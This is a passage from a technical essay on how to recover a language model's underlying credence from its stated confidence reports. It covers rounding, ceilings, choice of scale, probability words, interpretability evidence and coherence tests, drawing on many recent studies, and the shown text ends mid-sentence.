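Suppose a model has a credence of 0.93 and rounds its reports to the nearest 0.05. If nothing varies between runs, it reports 0.95 every time, and averaging more reports does not remove the error of 0.02.

Now suppose the model's reasoning shifts the number slightly in each run, before rounding, by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A value of 0.91 becomes 0.90, and a value of 0.94 becomes 0.95. Over many runs, the reports are:

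| Report | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 3% | 40% | 50% | 7% |

The reports average 0.930, which recovers the credence even though no single report equals it. Sound engineers rely on the same effect when they add faint noise, called dither, to a recording before rounding it.

The noise has to be large enough relative to the gap between round numbers. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the model would report 0.90 in 31% of runs and 0.95 in 69%, and the average would converge to 0.935. A standard deviation of 0.02 is enough to reduce the error to less than 0.1 percentage points.

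The noise also has to come before the rounding. Suppose the reasoning always arrives at 0.93, and the only random step is the choice between the tokens "90" and "95". The average is 0.93 only if the model gives these tokens probabilities of exactly 0.4 and 0.6, which nothing guarantees. Even if it did, changing the temperature would move the average.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested averaging on real reports. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Averaging four reports restored some of the fine differences between questions. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values covered 92% of single reports but only 45% of averages. The averages were also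 better at showing which answers to discard. A score for accuracy as the least confident answers are removed rose from 0.713 to 0.734. But averaging did not correct the overall miscalibration, as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, stayed at about 0.24.

Weighting the digits by their token probabilities, as described earlier, gave a similar score (0.736) from a single call. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied the weights to both digits of a percentage, which raised the number of distinct values on the film reviews from 8 to 630.

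The method is only approximate when both digits are uncertain. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 90 or 85, so its mean report is 87.5. The first digit contributes 10 × 8.5 = 85 in either case, but the second digit's probabilities depend on which first digit the model wrote. The method therefore gives 85 if the model wrote a 9 first and 90 if it wrote an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the usual interfaces return probabilities only for the text the model wrote.

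### Why noise doesn't cancel a ceiling

Rounding moves some values up and others down, so its errors can cancel. A ceiling only moves values down. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the model replaces any value above its ceiling with the ceiling itself. Two ceilings give these long-run averages:

| Credence | Average with a ceiling of 1.00 | Average with a ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
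| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| 0.93 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| 0.97 | 0.962 | 0.938 |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.944 |

The second ceiling represents a model whose reports never exceed 95%. For a credence of 0.97, its average report is more than three percentage points too low, and more runs make the average more precise without correcting this error. Credences of 0.97 and 0.99 also become hard to tell apart, since their average reports differ by about half a point.

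The median is unaffected as long as fewer than half the runs reach the ceiling. It equals the credence in all four rows when the ceiling is 1.00, but only in the first two when the ceiling is 0.95. In the other two rows it is 0.95. A researcher can also treat each report at the ceiling as meaning "this much or more" and infer the credence from the share of such reports and the spread of the rest. Statisticians use this method for censored data, such as incomes recorded only as "over £100,000". It requires knowing the shape of the noise, and it fails if every report is at the ceiling.

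Some small models come close to that. In a preregistered test, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) gave seven models 524 trivia questions. Six of the seven reported a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of the trials that produced a readable number. Two of them never went below 50%. The reports still carried a little information. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one from the same model, the right one had the higher confidence 53% to 68% of the time, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 50%.

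These results apply to models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a one-sentence request for confidence and run without random sampling. They aren't evidence about leading models, or about the same small models given a fuller prompt. On Dai and Wang's questions, the equivalent figure for GPT-5.2 was 88%. But Cacioli is right that when a model gives nearly the same number every time, no later rescaling can recover the lost distinctions from its reports, whether or not the model still represents them internally.

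### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang tried twelve other scales to see whether any of them preserved more information. They converted every report to a number between 0 and 1 and measured how well it separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task itself. On this measure, 0 means that the confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that nothing is lost. These are the averages for the six models and a smaller seventh:

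| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Each step on the best scale, 0–20, equals five percentage points, so a model that already rounds to multiples of five loses no precision by using it. The models also used more of this scale. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's reports were about as varied as an even choice among three values on the 0–100 scale and among seven on the 0–20 scale. The 0–20 scale's advantage over the 0–100 scale was the same size at temperatures 0, 0.3 and 1 in the two models Dai and Wang checked.

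Raising the bottom of the scale did not help. Starting the scale at 20 made little difference, but starting it at 60 reduced the score for every model, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept writing numbers near 100 instead of spreading out over the new range. A report of 90 means 0.90 on the usual scale but (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100, so a model that writes 90 regardless of the scale would seem less confident on the new one.

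Unusual ranges were also worse than the standard one. On a scale from 7 to 79, multiples of five still made up 70% to 81% of each model's reports. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the reports fell clearly outside the range. Even changing the top from 100 to 97 lowered every model's score by 0.02.

A 0–20 scale is a sensible default for asking a model how confident it is in its answers, but a poor choice for rare events, because a credence of 0.01 has to be reported as either 0 or 0.05. The score measures how well confidence tracks correctness, so a higher score doesn't show that the reports are closer to the model's credence.

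### What "likely" means to a model

Words offer fewer steps than numbers, and the researcher must also work out what each step means. Cacioli tried a ten-phrase scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" on the same small models. Five of them had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly when asked for a percentage, but got fewer than 5% right when asked for a phrase. The instructions told them to rate "the answer above" before there was one, so they may have rated their confidence without answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* avoided this problem by showing the larger Gemma 3 27B an answer before asking for a phrase.

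A researcher has to turn probability words into numbers before averaging them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on the values of "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51% across models, compared with about 37% in older surveys of people. People disagree about this word too, with values ranging from 17% to 89% in studies cited by Ulmer and colleagues.

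Models gave most of the other expressions slightly higher numbers than people do, so a researcher who converts a model's "unlikely" with a table based on human surveys will tend to get a number that is too low. A table based on another model may also be inaccurate, because models differ from each other. The numbers for "probable" and "improbable" summed to 91 on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points between models.

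Even a model's own table may not describe how it uses the words. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate request what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number. Llama 3 8B's was 28 points off, which is worse than the 25-point average error from answering 50 every time.

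Some of this error is unavoidable when a model uses few values. If it has k values spaced evenly over the scale, each covers an interval 100/k points wide. The average distance from a point in the interval to its middle is a quarter of the width, or 25/k points. GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its error could not have been below 25/9 = 2.8 points, and it was 5.0. As with the credence of 0.93, repetition can't reduce this minimum if the model returns the same number each time it is asked.

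### When the model's own opinion leaks in

The number a model assigns to a word also depends on whether it believes the statement. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that…" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The right response depends only on Maria's choice of word. But with trivia statements, the six models that best matched human readings gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. The models' gap remained at temperature 1, at 11 to 28 points for three OpenAI models.

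These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at keeping the two opinions separate. The problem matters most when a researcher uses a second model to translate the first one's words into numbers. If the first model writes "it is possible that the bill will pass", the second model's number may partly reflect its own opinion of the bill. Replacing the bill with a neutral placeholder, such as "event X", would probably remove that influence, but averaging many translations would not.

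Models' use of probability words also varies with language and context. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4's median number for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' choice of hedges depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. A model could therefore express the same credence as "likely" in one conversation and "possible" in another.

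### Treating a phrase as a distribution

Using a single number for "likely" leaves out this uncertainty about its meaning. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead represent each phrase by a distribution over probabilities. They argue that a speaker may use "high confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, and that different people understand the phrase differently. For "maybe", for example, they suggest Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.22. For radiology reports, they fitted the distributions to a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases.

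In a calibration test, a case labelled "maybe" then counts partly towards every range of probabilities, with about 30% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering "likely" by five points to correct overconfidence may give a distribution that no ordinary phrase describes, so Wang and colleagues instead change how often each phrase is used. For instance, their method might replace 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

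Repetition achieves little when a model keeps choosing the same word. Suppose the distribution for "likely" has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and a model answers "likely" in all of 1,000 runs. The reports don't vary, so the usual standard error is zero. But every run shares the same uncertainty about what "likely" means, which sets another variance floor. The best estimate of the credence is still 0.70, give or take 0.14. A mixture of "likely" and "maybe" would be more informative, because it would suggest that the credence lies near the boundary between them.

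### Measuring the likelihood of phrases

A researcher with access to the output layer can calculate the probability that a model would write a given phrase, without having the model choose one, by multiplying the token probabilities along the phrase. The researcher can do this for several phrases and add up the probabilities of those that mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase has changed, but the total for urgent action is 0.60 both times.

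Dixon compared this measure with printed probabilities on 200 short market commentaries. The task was to decide whether each commentary described a market that favoured risky investments, one that avoided them, or a mixed picture, or gave too little information to say. The phrase probabilities gave the right category the highest probability for 88.5% of the commentaries, compared with 81.5% for the printed numbers, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 13). The phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score, by 0.144.

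This is good evidence that, at least on this task, printed numbers leave out information that the output layer contains. Rounding is probably not the whole explanation, since it would seldom change which of four categories ranks highest. The phrases named states of the market, so the experiment doesn't show that the likelihoods of "probable" or "unlikely" would work equally well.

The phrase probabilities themselves are not credences either. In a separate test where the correct probabilities were known, Dixon found almost no correlation between the uncertainty of two small OpenAI models' phrase probabilities and that of the correct ones. After a correction fitted to other cases, the correlation rose to 0.74. But because the correction is fitted to correct probabilities, it estimates those probabilities rather than what the model believes.

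In the same test, variation between repeated measurements accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, so further repeats would have reduced the error very little. Paraphrases moved the corrected estimates beyond a preset margin in at most 6% of cases, but placing the evidence before the definitions of the categories did so in 29% of cases for one model and 19% for the other.

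## Evidence from inside the model

Keeling and Street wanted a mechanism that would make a model's reports follow its credence. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* did so, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. It found that a stated confidence comes mostly from an evaluation that the model made and stored before it was asked for its confidence.

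In the main experiment, the prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break, and a request to rate the answer with a phrase. The prompt ended in a colon, and the model wrote its rating next. *Activations* are the intermediate results that each layer of the model stores for a token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request that follows it. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, editing that activation should have little effect on the rating.

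The researchers intervened in five ways:

- Steering. They found a direction in the activations that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials, and pushed the activation along it. At the line break this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
- Patching. They overwrote the answer with average activations from other trials, which sent ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
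- Noising. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.
- Swapping. They moved the activation at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell by more than it did after a swap between two high-confidence trials.
- Blocking. Stopping the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit, stopping it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

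The swap is the strongest evidence of these, because it changed only the stored activation and kept the question and answer the same. The other effects are partial. In the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers call storage and retrieval the dominant route to a rating but acknowledge that there are others.

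The stored evaluation is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38% in layer 40. A separate analysis in the same paper gives about 75% at the line break and 20% just before the answer. But stated confidence was no better than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, token probabilities identified the right answer 75% of the time, and stated confidence did so 71% of the time.

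The main results held in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering. Nobody has published the same interventions on a leading closed model, and outsiders couldn't run them.

If a researcher asks for a confidence 100 times with the question and answer fixed, the text before the line break is identical each time, so all 100 runs retrieve essentially the same evaluation. Averaging the reports removes the noise in retrieving and writing the number, but not any error in the evaluation, because every report shares it.

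### A missing signal or a faulty readout

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative for two reasons. The model may have no internal information that distinguishes the answers it is likely to get right, or it may have that information but lose or distort it when it produces the number. A small model that reports 95% for everything could have either problem.

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the readout is faulty. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of the activations predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions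 have a cosine of 1).

Perpendicular directions are limited evidence of separate information, because the quantities they represent can still be correlated. Height and arm span are separate axes on a graph, but taller people tend to have longer arms, so either measurement ranks people in much the same order. Miao and Ungar's steering results are more persuasive. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along its confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. Steering the stated confidence to match the accuracy probe's estimate improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

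They also found that the relation between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy depended on how Qwen was asked. The two were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26, when Qwen rated its chances without solving the problem. They were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63, when it solved the problem and rated itself in one response. A researcher who asks for the solution and the rating together may therefore get a worse readout in every run.

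Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced where in the model the inflation arises. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had rated highly, and kept those where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers such as 90 over low ones such as 10. They then looked for the components responsible. In Qwen2.5-3B, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections accounted for most of the effect. Removing the equivalent connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Eight of the ten most important components in Qwen recurred across three sets of questions, so the inflation probably isn't specific to one subject.

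Steering ten components cut the calibration error on one dataset from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Some of this improvement may come from lowering every report, since a model that always reports its average accuracy has no calibration error. In Llama, the intervention with the lowest calibration error did not have the best Brier score. Zhao and colleagues stress that their measure tracks stated confidence, not the model's real uncertainty. They found a source of inflated confidence but didn't show that the model computes an accurate credence before the inflation occurs.

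### Why more samples don't repair a readout

Suppose a model does have a credence, and the log-odds of its reports scatter around 1.5 + 0.5 × the log-odds of that credence. Averaging in log-odds and converting back gives:

| Credence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average report | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Every run passes through the same distorting step, so averaging more runs does not reduce the persistent error, which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.60.

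As with the pull towards the middle, a researcher could reverse the distortion only by learning its formula from another source. Even then, near 0.60, a one-point error in the average would become an error of nearly four points in the recovered credence.

### Training the report

If the information is present, training might teach a model to report it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli used the number of correct answers to set a target confidence between 5% and 95% for each question, then trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

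The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, so the model had no examples of when to be unsure, and the training failed. Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, a change made after seeing the failure. The table shows how often each measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one on 1,000 new questions, where chance is 50%:

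| Measure | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 55% |
| Token probabilities before training | 70% |
| Probes of the activations before training | 62% to 84% |
| Stated confidence after the preregistered training | 51% |
| Stated confidence after the revised training | 77% |
| Stated confidence after training on shuffled targets | 50% |

The first three rows are good evidence that this model's readout is faulty, because its activations distinguish right from wrong answers far better than its reports do. The evidence from retraining is weaker. The retrained model reported 5% or 95% for 992 of the 1,000 questions, and it was right on 22% of the questions where it reported 5% and 77% of those where it reported 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%, so the training changed its answers as well as its confidence. On a different benchmark, the ranking improved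 only from 54% to 62%.

Another problem with recovering a credence this way is that the targets count *correct* answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten may be firmly convinced of it, but its target is 5%. The training therefore moves reports towards the probability of being right, whatever the model believes.

### Stated and internal confidence on the same items

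In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and confidence based on token probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in each of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma, the activation just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token-based confidence, and neither measure helped to predict the other once the activation was known. The researchers conclude that both are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. That state formed before the answer, unlike in the trivia experiment, probably because these were multiple-choice questions and the model had already read the options.

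*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three signals on 842 questions, after adjusting each for calibration. Its internal signal was a probe that predicts whether the model's sampled answers will disagree. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence, so higher is better:

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
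|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error mainly because it stays close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. Before the adjustment, its correlation with the probe was only 0.09. However, the probe may be detecting that some topics are harder than others, rather than anything like doubt. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first became useful.

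*Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) compared GPT-4o's declared confidence with a measure based on token probability, using financial news. GPT-4o read a story about a company, wrote A if it was good for the share price or B if it was bad, and then declared a confidence. The second measure came from the probability of the token "A", and its correlation with declared confidence was 0.38 (0.74 by rank). Trading on every story gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 4.24. Keeping only stories with high token-based confidence raised it to 5.15, while keeping only those with high declared confidence gave 3.71. The paper's introduction calls 3.71 significantly lower, but the reported test found no significant difference from 4.24, so selecting stories by declared confidence had no detectable benefit or harm.

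Chen and colleagues then took 500 stories on which the model was nearly undecided and reran each one 100 times. For the same story, declared confidence was 3.4 points higher on average when the lottery had drawn A than when it had drawn B. A model that leans towards good news should be more confident in A, but the gap was still 2.2 points for stories where A was the less likely letter. Swapping the meanings of the letters in half the prompts would cancel this bias if the model favours the letter A, but not if it is more confident about good news in general.

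The token probabilities aren't obviously a better candidate for the credence. Across several variants of the prompt, GPT-4o gave its preferred letter an average probability of about 98%. In the main test, even for the fifth of stories with the highest token-based confidence, the classifications matched the direction of the share price only 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore use these probabilities only to rank stories.

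### From an answer to an event

Most of this evidence concerns a model's confidence in an answer it has given. For a yes-or-no question, that confidence is easy to convert to a credence. If the model has a confidence of 0.7 in "no, the bill won't pass", its credence that the bill will pass is 0.3. But a model asked directly for a probability has no earlier answer to evaluate. If it writes "30%", an evaluation stored after that number might concern whether 30% is a good estimate. That is different from a credence in the event, since someone can be certain that 50% is the right probability of heads while having a credence of only 0.5 in heads.

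The internal signals may also depend on how familiar a fact is, which is useful for answering trivia but much less so for forecasting a vote. The finance study comes closest to forecasting, but it measured outputs, not activations. A more direct test would swap activations between forecasts of different events and check whether each reported probability moves toward the one originally reported for the other event.

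A signal that predicts correctness may also not affect what the model does. In Gemma, probes could read both correctness and confidence at the token after the line break, but the interventions there did not change the rating. Conversely, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet for all four models, it improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer. In the invented case of the bill, training a probe on the outcomes of many bills would push its estimate toward 0.45, the correct probability, even though the model bets according to a credence of 0.60.

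## Coherence tests that separate noise from persistent error

Repeating one question can't reveal that the mean report for the bill, 0.72, is 0.12 above the model's credence, because every report contains the same error. Also asking for the probability that the bill will *not* pass can help. Suppose those reports average 0.40. The two averages add up to 1.12 instead of 1, so if the model's credences are coherent, at least one average differs from its credence. More runs would only measure the excess more precisely. The sum does not show where the excess comes from. In the invented case, all of it is in the first average, but an error of 0.06 in each would give the same sum.

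Someone who sold the model a one-dollar ticket on each outcome at these prices would take in $1.12 and pay out exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a *Dutch book*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when they break the rules of probability theory. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scored forecasts of events based on stock returns by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them. The profit was larger when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it about tenfold.

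Different distortions break different rules. Suppose a model has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three candidates for a job, one of whom must get it. With enough runs, the average reports would add up as follows:

| Distortion of the reports | First candidate wins + first candidate loses | All three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 points added to each | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Pull towards 0.5, with an offset of 0.083 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
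| Log-odds doubled | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Replaced by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is why passing such tests is weak evidence that reports match credences. Failing them is more informative but still ambiguous, because the credences themselves may be incoherent.

Noise also makes reports violate the coherence rules. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, one report for a statement and one for its negation will sum to 5.6 points above or below 100% on average, even with no distortion. A coherence test therefore needs to ask each of the related questions several times.

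### An early test on four models

Zhu and Griffiths combined the two in 2024. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. One pair was whether a random day in England in 2025 would be icy and whether it would be snowy. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of A, of B, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other, answering every prompt five times at temperature 1.

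The researchers combined these estimates into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. If every report contains the same offset d, the average of an expression depends on how many more terms it adds than it subtracts:

| Expression | Surplus of added terms | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | d |
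| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2d |

All four models showed this pattern, as people do. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also show the pattern, with averages of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the reports reflect credences.

If there are, the test can supply the offset needed to correct a mean report. It can even do so when the pull is towards some value other than 0.5. Suppose that

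mean report = a × credence + c,

with the same a and c for every question. An expression with a surplus of 1 then averages c, and the mean reports for an event and its negation add up to a + 2c. If c is 0.083 and the sum is 1, then a is 0.833 and the pull is towards 0.5. If the sum is only 0.833, then a is 0.667 and the pull is towards 0.25. A mean report of 0.30 would correspond to a credence of 0.26 in the first case and 0.325 in the second. The method fails if compound events have a larger offset than simple ones, which the Bayesian Sampler allows.

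Zhu and Griffiths also plotted the variance of the five repeats against their mean and found an inverted U, with the most variance around 0.5 and the least near 0 and 1. Both Probability Theory plus Noise and the Bayesian Sampler predict this shape, because a count of cases varies most when the event happens in about half of them. In the earlier example with ten cases and b = 1, the standard deviation was 8 points at a credence of 0.9 and would be 13 points at 0.5.

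The data therefore do not distinguish between the two theories, which predict the same averages for the expressions and a similar curve for the scatter. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, but the experiment included none. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of an analogy between next-word prediction training and Bayesian inference, not because of a result. The inverted U is also weak evidence for either theory, since noise of constant size in log-odds would produce one too.

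### How much of a violation is noise

Asking every question twice is the simplest way to find out how much noise contributes to a violation. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The test had 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as one sentence implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. For each label, Jev gave one probability that the label applied and another that it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average.

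To estimate the noise, the researchers compared the sum from the first round of questions with the sum from the second. The difference between two equally noisy sums has √2 times the standard deviation of the noise in one, so dividing the difference by √2 gives the violation that a perfectly coherent model with the same noise would show. Jev's violation was about five times as large. Because the squares of the noise and the persistent error add up to the squared violation, noise accounts for only about 4% of the squared violation, and more runs would hardly reduce it.

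Jev seems to assign too much probability to statements that name a single label. Its probabilities that a label applies averaged 0.380 instead of the 0.333 that coherence requires, so the three labels of an item added up to 1.14 on average. Its probabilities that a label does *not* apply averaged about 0.674, close to the required 0.667. A pull towards 0.5 would not explain both averages, because one strong enough to raise the first to 0.380 would have lowered the second to 0.620.

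On the same questions, the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, were less coherent than its stated probabilities. Its stated probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of 1 by 0.122 on average. Its token probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, missed by 0.293. By this token measure, the model favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Hofweber and colleagues propose a similar measure, the assent ratio, as a definition of credence, so on their account this model's credences would be badly incoherent.

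### Coherence through a hidden cause

Sums may be too easy a test for current models, which can simply subtract a probability from 1 while reasoning. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, uses the law of total probability instead:

P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z) + P(not z) × P(X given not z).

In one item, three sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives its record of past reports. One of them, the Gazette, has a correct probability of 0.258 of being careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

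A model estimates each of these quantities in a separate call, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash compares the model's direct answer with the answer its components imply, and calls the difference in log-odds the *residual*. If the components implied 0.307 but the direct answer was 0.40, the residual would be −0.405 − (−0.814) = 0.41. The test doesn't require the components to be correct.

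A residual can come from noise or from persistent incoherence. To separate them, Potash put some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each residual is then modelled as

residual = persistent part + noise,

where the persistent part is the same in all three wordings. The variance among the three residuals, averaged over many items, estimates the noise variance. Averaging the three residuals for one item leaves a third of that variance, so

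(persistent part)² = (average of the three residuals)² − noise variance / 3,

again averaged over items. Without the subtraction, a coherent but noisy model would look incoherent. With noise of 0.53, for example, its three-wording averages would typically be 0.53/√3 = 0.31 away from zero.

Two of the seven models in the test show why the distinction matters. The fourth row follows from the second and third:

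| Log-odds | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size of the residual, one wording | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Persistent part (95% interval) | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Typical residual after averaging three wordings | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first row is the mean absolute value over 90 items. The other rows cover the items with three wordings and show root mean squares, which give more weight to large residuals.

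With one wording, GLM and Gemini look about equally incoherent, with typical residuals of 0.54 and 0.57. Averaging over many more wordings would reduce GLM's residual to 0.11 but Gemini's only to 0.28. This difference is uncertain because the two intervals overlap.

Each wording was sent only once, so the noise figure mixes wording noise with run-to-run noise. The estimate of persistent error is still valid because the subtraction removes both, but it is unclear whether repeating the same prompt or rewording it would reduce the noise more. Potash says averaging several samples would reduce GLM's instability. If most of that instability came from wording, averaging a hundred runs of one prompt would leave it almost unchanged. The three wordings are also close paraphrases with the same response scale, so any error they share counts as persistent.

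GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent models. On average, their direct answers were within 2 percentage points of the answers their components implied. The persistent part was small for GPT (0.08), and the test detected none for Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.27) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.35) were similar to Gemini. More reasoning didn't go with more coherence. GPT and Opus used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

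These results suggest that reports will be hard to correct with a formula, because most of the persistent part differed from item to item in both size and direction. Gemini's direct answers were too low by 0.11 on average, relative to its components, but removing this shared error would reduce its persistent part only from 0.28 to 0.26. A single offset, like the one worked out above, would leave nearly all of the persistent part uncorrected.

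Simpler tests would have missed the problem too, because the probabilities each model gave to the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Residuals were also close to zero for calculations with every number supplied. They were largest when the prompt described the sources in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims. Gemini's mean residual in those cases reached 0.64.

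A large residual also suggests that an answer may be factually wrong. In every model, direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with residuals below 0.1. Part of this difference is automatic, since two conflicting answers can't both be correct. Which answer is more accurate depends on the model. When the conflict was large, the answer implied by the components was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Even if we could reliably pick the more accurate answer, we still wouldn't know which one is closer to the model's credence.

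### What ten runs can repair

Forecasts of real events allow a similar calculation with repeated runs instead of wordings. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Another model wrote related questions for each one. Some asked about the opposite outcome, and others divided the possible outcomes into three or more groups that could not overlap. The researchers ran the forecaster ten times on every question and compared the average with a single run:

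| Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Squared error, one run | Squared error, ten-run average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.047 | 0.011 | 76% |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes | 0.224 | 0.176 | 21% |

If the errors were pure independent noise, averaging ten runs would divide the squared error by ten, a reduction of 90%. A persistent part would not shrink at all. The reduction is therefore 0.9 times the share of the squared error that is noise:

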